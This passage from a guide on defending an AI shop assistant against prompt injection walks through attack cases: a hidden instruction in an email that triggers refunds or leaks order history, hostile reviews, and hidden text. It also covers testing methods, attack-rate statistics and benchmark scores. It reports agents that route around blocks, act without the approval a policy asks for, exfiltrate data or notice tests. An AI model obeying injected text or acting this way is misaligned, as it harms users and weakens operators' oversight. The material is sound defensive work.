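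Even a careful person can make mistakes when a request for approval doesn't show what matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that someone who isn't a computer expert may not understand the command on the screen. A person may also overlook data hidden in invisible characters, and an email is harder to check through a voice assistant than by reading it.

The scope of the person's approval also matters. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice reads a reply and approves the agent's next use of the email tool. The agent then follows an injected instruction and uses that approval to send her private data, and the software blocks the reply she wanted to send. If her approval covers only the exact message, the software blocks the private data instead. An attacker who can time the agent's actions may still learn one small fact, namely whether the private data was identical to the approved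 reply.

PRUDENTIA can ask the user to approve a source instead of an action. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can approve the email once rather than approve ten actions. This saves time, but a hidden eleventh item would also be trusted, so approving the source is safest when the user can see all of it.

### The shop assistant, redesigned

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user is honest, but the shop's users are strangers. Its developers therefore shouldn't let a model write a plan from a customer's email. They can write the plans themselves, because customers ask for only a few kinds of thing. The new assistant works like this:

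1. A customer who wants help with an order signs in on the shop's website. The software then knows who she is, whatever her message claims.
2. A model without tools reads her message and fills in a form. It picks the type of request from a fixed list and the order from her own orders.
3. If she wants a refund, ordinary code checks the form against the shop's records. It either pays or passes the case to a member of staff.
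4. Code writes any statement about a refund from a template. A model answers the other questions, and the software checks the links and sends the reply to the address on her account.

For customer *c* and order *o*, the code pays automatically only if

$$\text{owner}(o)=c \;\wedge\; \text{returned}(o) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{refunded}(o) \;\wedge\; \text{price}(o)\le £200$$

The model only proposes *o*. The code takes the amount from the order and returns the money to the card used for the purchase, so the form needs no field for the amount or the card. The code marks an order as refunded when it issues the refund, so it can't refund the same order twice.

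Staff handle the refund requests that the code can't settle, such as those for a vase that arrived in pieces or a sofa that cost more than £200. They see the order record, the customer's own words and the exact payment, not a model's summary, and their approval covers only that payment. If the code can settle 27 of the 30 requests that arrive in a day, staff have three to read.

Reviews go to a separate model whose only other input is the product question. This model has no customer data and no tools, and its answer can appear only in the reply, so a hostile review can't start a refund or reveal an order.

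With the old assistant, a thief could email a string of symbols that makes it call the payment tool and refund £200 to his account. In the new system, he has to sign in, and his string can at most make the model propose a refund for one of his own orders. If he hasn't returned the goods, the code sends the case to staff. Even an attack that controlled the model every time couldn't trigger an automatic refund he wasn't owed. He can still lie to staff about a broken vase, as he could before the shop had an assistant.

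A thief could attack the assistant through an innocent customer. Suppose he sends her a fake delivery notice with a hidden instruction to forward her order history to him, and she pastes it into a message asking the shop whether it is genuine. The old assistant could look up her orders and email them to him. The new software sends replies only to the address on her account and blocks links outside the shop's list, so her history doesn't reach him. But the hidden text could still make the model tell her that the notice is genuine.

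A leaked prompt would also be less useful to an attacker, because the new prompt describes only the form and tone of replies, while passwords and payment checks stay in the server's code. For example, an attacker who learned that refunds require a returned parcel would still have to return one to get a refund.

The new design doesn't prevent the assistant from giving false answers. A review could cause it to wrongly describe a heater as safe to use in a bathroom, and no check on payments or recipients would catch the error. The shop can take safety information directly from the manufacturer's instructions and show opinions from reviews as quotations. If neither source answers a question, the shop has to accept the risk of a false reply or have a staff member answer.

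## Testing a defended system and deciding whether to deploy it

On paper, the redesigned shop assistant can't pay a refund that nobody is owed. The shop should still have someone attack it before launch, because code has bugs and designers overlook things. The assessor works in this order:

1. Fix the specification, adding the number of attempts the attacker gets. He also sets the pass mark now, since it is tempting to lower it after seeing the results.
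2. Attack the system with the defence switched off.
3. Repeat the same attacks with the defence on.
4. Tell the attackers how the defence works and let them change their attacks to beat it.
5. Use both an automated search and human testers.
6. Send ordinary customers' emails through the system, with and without the defence, and count how many get a correct answer.
7. Test again after any change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

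People often test a filter without rerunning the same attacks with it off. If 300 attacks fail whether the filter is on or off, the filter may be doing nothing.

The assessor can test some defences without any attack text. For the refund code, he takes the model's place and fills in the form himself. He tries an order that belongs to someone else, one that the customer hasn't returned, one that cost £201 and one that the shop has already refunded. He should also send two valid requests for the same order at the same time, in case the code pays both before it records either. If the code handles all of these correctly, even an attacker who fully controls the model should be unable to get a refund that breaks the shop's rules.

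He does need attack text for the parts that depend on the model's judgement, such as answers based on reviews. A program can try thousands of variations overnight, while people are better at thinking of a new approach. He should withhold some attacks from the shop's developers so that they can't tune the defence to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution in its tests of fixed jailbreaks, where half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

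The test messages should look like the shop's real ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of a recent Anthropic model whose output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Obviously fake details in the shop's test, such as an email from "attacker@example.com" about order 12345, could likewise make the results a poorer guide to how its model will behave in real use.

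Attack results need to appear beside a measure of ordinary usefulness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, compared with 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. At 300 emails a day, those rates would mean about two needless refusals with Haiku 5.5 and nine with Haiku 4.5. The shop's figures would probably be lower, since Anthropic's test included sensitive subjects that rarely come up in questions about parcels.

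Haiku 5.5 also shows why a system needs a new test when its model changes. When it wrote code or used a computer, it resisted adaptive attackers about as well as Anthropic's larger models. On another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, however, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, mainly because of its results when operating a screen. A company that switched to this cheaper model could make its screen-operating agent easier to attack, even if it changed nothing else.

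### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the assessor makes 300 attempts at one goal and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

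If all 300 attack attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, all 300 would fail less than one time in 20. If three of the 300 had succeeded, the measured rate would be 1%, but the upper bound would be about 2.6%.

A rate of 1% gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

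$$1-(1-p)^k$$

which comes to about 63% for 100 attempts. The table shows how this changes with the rate, and how long a clean run the assessor would need to establish each one:

| Success rate per attempt | Clean attempts needed | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

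A person can't write 30,000 attacks, and even a program may take a long time to do it. When an attacker can send thousands of emails, testing alone is therefore a poor way to show that attacks succeed rarely enough.

### When attempts aren't independent

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. In a test, this usually makes a system look safer than it is. For example, the 300 attempts might consist of ten attack texts sent 30 times each. A text that fails once because of its wording will probably fail the other 29 times too, so the assessor has learned about only ten texts. The upper bound on the share of similar texts that would work is then 26% instead of 1%. Repeating attempts also can't provide a bound for kinds of attack that the assessor didn't try.

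The error often goes the other way in a forecast of what an attacker will achieve. If nine of ten scenarios never fail and the tenth fails 10% of the time, the average rate is 1%, and the formula predicts a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. But an attacker who picks a scenario at random and stays with it has only a 10% chance.

Published results show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

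However, an attacker who reads each reply can improve the next attempt, so the formula may understate the chance of success. After the first success, the formula is nearly useless because the thief now has a text that works. If it works half the time, his next 100 emails should bring about 50 refunds instead of one. Limiting the total the assistant can pay out in an hour would help, because the limit applies however good the attack is.

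For each goal, the assessor should report the number of different attack texts, the number of repeats and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, because a total such as "no successes in 300 attempts" doesn't show how many of the attempts were repeats or how many scenarios they covered.

### Reading developers' scores

A published score depends on who attacked, how many attempts they had, which safeguards were on and what counted as a success. Results can vary widely even for a single model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a screen with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

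The last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later screen tests had 14 scenarios. If this test also had 14, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios from a persistent attacker.

The next table compares scores for newer models. VentureBeat also reported the figures for Opus 4.8. Schneier quotes Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest come from OpenAI's card for Astra.

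| Model and test | Attacker | What the score counts | Developer's extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | Gray Swan's adaptive program | Each attempt | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing code | Gray Swan's adaptive program | Each attempt | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's Gray Swan set | Fixed attacks | Any success in 15 | Off | 2.0% |
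| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Gray Swan set | Fixed attacks | Any success in 15 | Possibly some | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Gray Swan set | Fixed attacks | Any success in 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Gray Swan set | Fixed attacks | Any success in 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own indirect test | GPT-Red | Each attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different collections of attacks, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Anthropic's collection has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese news service TechFeed. OpenAI's has 1,810, some of them from a later round of Gray Swan's contest. Sol was tested on both, and its two scores show the effect of this difference. Sol also allows a rough comparison: Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's collection, and Astra's was just under a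 third of Sol's on OpenAI's. That suggests Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but only weakly, because the safeguards differed as well.

On OpenAI's own test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction, compared with only about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so Astra had probably been trained on attacks similar to those in the test. The Gray Swan figure therefore seems a better guide to how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

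A buyer should also check whether a low score leaves out harmful actions that the agent admitted to the user, as the scores from Gray Swan's second contest do.

Google is harder to compare. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, but prompt injection isn't one of its risk areas. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 mentions attack rates of up to 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but those figures appeared in material from Anthropic, a competitor.

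Outside organisations have taken part in many of these tests, which is different from checking the results. Gray Swan supplied the attacks for both companies and evaluated Astra. Its involvement is useful but not fully independent, because it works with the developers. According to TechFeed, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI helped develop Anthropic's version of the benchmark. The UK institute, METR and Frontier Design also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security, but that doesn't mean they confirmed any of the percentages in the table. OpenAI measured its 0.21% figure itself.

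A score of zero needs to be interpreted with the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's software. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of them, so the safeguards appear to have helped a great deal. But zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios still leaves an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed, and the attackers had only ten attempts at each.

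Independent researchers sometimes find weaknesses that a developer's tests missed. In September 2026 Willison wrote about Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode, a feature that Anthropic relies on to protect users of its coding agent from injections. Anthropic had recently made it the default. Rehberger claims that the attack has a high success rate.

### Signs of a misleading test

Several faults should make a buyer doubt a good result:

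- The attacks all come from a fixed public list. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them, and Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for much the same reason.
- The scorer accepts partial output, or reads only the final reply and so can miss a payment.
- The defended system refuses nearly everything. An assistant that answers every email with an apology has an attack success rate of zero.
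- The report gives only an average, which can hide a scenario that often fails.
- The attackers had no time to adapt, or didn't know what they were trying to beat. The study of 12 defences found that results from such tests can collapse once an attacker adjusts.
- The tested version isn't the one on sale. It may have a different system prompt, different tools, or safeguards that a buyer has to add separately.

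The last fault can make a product look worse as well as better. Help Net Security notes that most of Haiku 5.5's injection tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production.

### Official and company advice on remaining risk

Models have become much more resistant since late 2025, but the warnings have hardly changed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025, the same month as David C's NCSC warning, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called defence an ongoing process that needs several layers and continual testing with adaptive attacks.

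Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate for an adaptive attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

More recent statements address the limits of a good test score. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.6 measure attempts in the company's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The warning concerned tests of whether the model respects restrictions, but the same reasoning applies equally to injection.

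Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). An agent may do things on outside websites that the user didn't ask for, and may try another route when something blocks it. Anthropic therefore tells operators to allow network connections only to the destinations an agent needs, and to review the list regularly. Approval covers everything an agent can do at a destination, so an approved site that accepts uploads could still receive stolen data.

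Publishing such warnings may also protect companies from blame when something goes wrong. But they would sell more if they could credibly claim to have solved the problem, so the lack of such claims suggests that they haven't.

### The deployment decision

The operator still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For each goal *g*, let $n_g$ be the expected number of attempts in a month, $p_g$ the chance that one succeeds, and $L_g$ the loss from a success after any money the operator can recover. The expected monthly loss is

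$$E = \sum_g n_g\,p_g\,L_g$$

Suppose the shop's managers are inclined to keep the old assistant, which could pay any account and look up any order. The table uses invented numbers. Each 1% rate is an upper bound from a run of 300 attempts in which no attack succeeded, since such a run doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

| Attacker's goal | Attempts a month | Success rate | Loss each time | Expected loss | Can the shop reverse it? | Decision |
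|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a stranger's account | 500 | 1% | £200 | £1,000 | Rarely | Withhold the tool |
| Another customer's records | 200 | 1% | £500 | £1,000 | No | Withhold access |
| False link in a reply | 400 | 1% | £300 | £1,200 | Partly | Allow only listed links |
| Overlong reply | 1,000 | 20% | £0.05 | £10 | No | Cap the length |
| Empty reply | 300 | 10% | £1 | £30 | Yes, by answering late | Retry without reviews |
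| Dangerous product advice | 50 | 1% | An injury | No sensible price | No | Use the manufacturer's text |

The number of attempts is the least reliable part of the calculation, because the attacker chooses it. A thief who finds a text that works won't stop at 500 emails. For losses the shop can't reverse, its managers should also ask how much it could lose in one night at worst and whether it could afford that.

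They might prefer to keep the payment tool and add a filter. If the filter stopped 80% of successful attacks, the expected loss from refunds would fall from £1,000 to £200 a month. But if only 20 honest customers a month need a refund to a different account, and a member of staff can handle each one for £3, withholding the tool would cost only £60 a month. It would then be the better choice, even though the filter works well.

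A filter makes more sense when the tool does a lot of useful work and its failures are small or easy to correct. For example, the shop gains from letting the assistant read reviews, and if a reply comes back empty, someone can send the answer later.

Asking for approval is a middle course, but it matters whether the model or the surrounding software enforces it. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Giving them a policy on when to ask the user cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of data exfiltration didn't improve (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The tests weren't limited to injected instructions, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker, but they show that a model told to ask first sometimes acts anyway. Code that holds a payment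 until a member of staff approves it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

On these figures, the shop shouldn't deploy the old assistant, with or without a filter. It can deploy the redesigned one if the refund code handles every hand-filled form correctly, ordinary customers still get correct answers, and safety questions go to the manufacturer's text or to staff. The shop can accept the risk of a wrong answer about the colour of a lampshade.

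The shop should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw a feature. An automatic refund that nobody was owed would mean a fault in the code or its records, because the design doesn't rely on the model to prevent such refunds. The shop should then switch off automatic refunds until someone finds the fault. In the meantime, staff would handle about 30 requests a day by hand.
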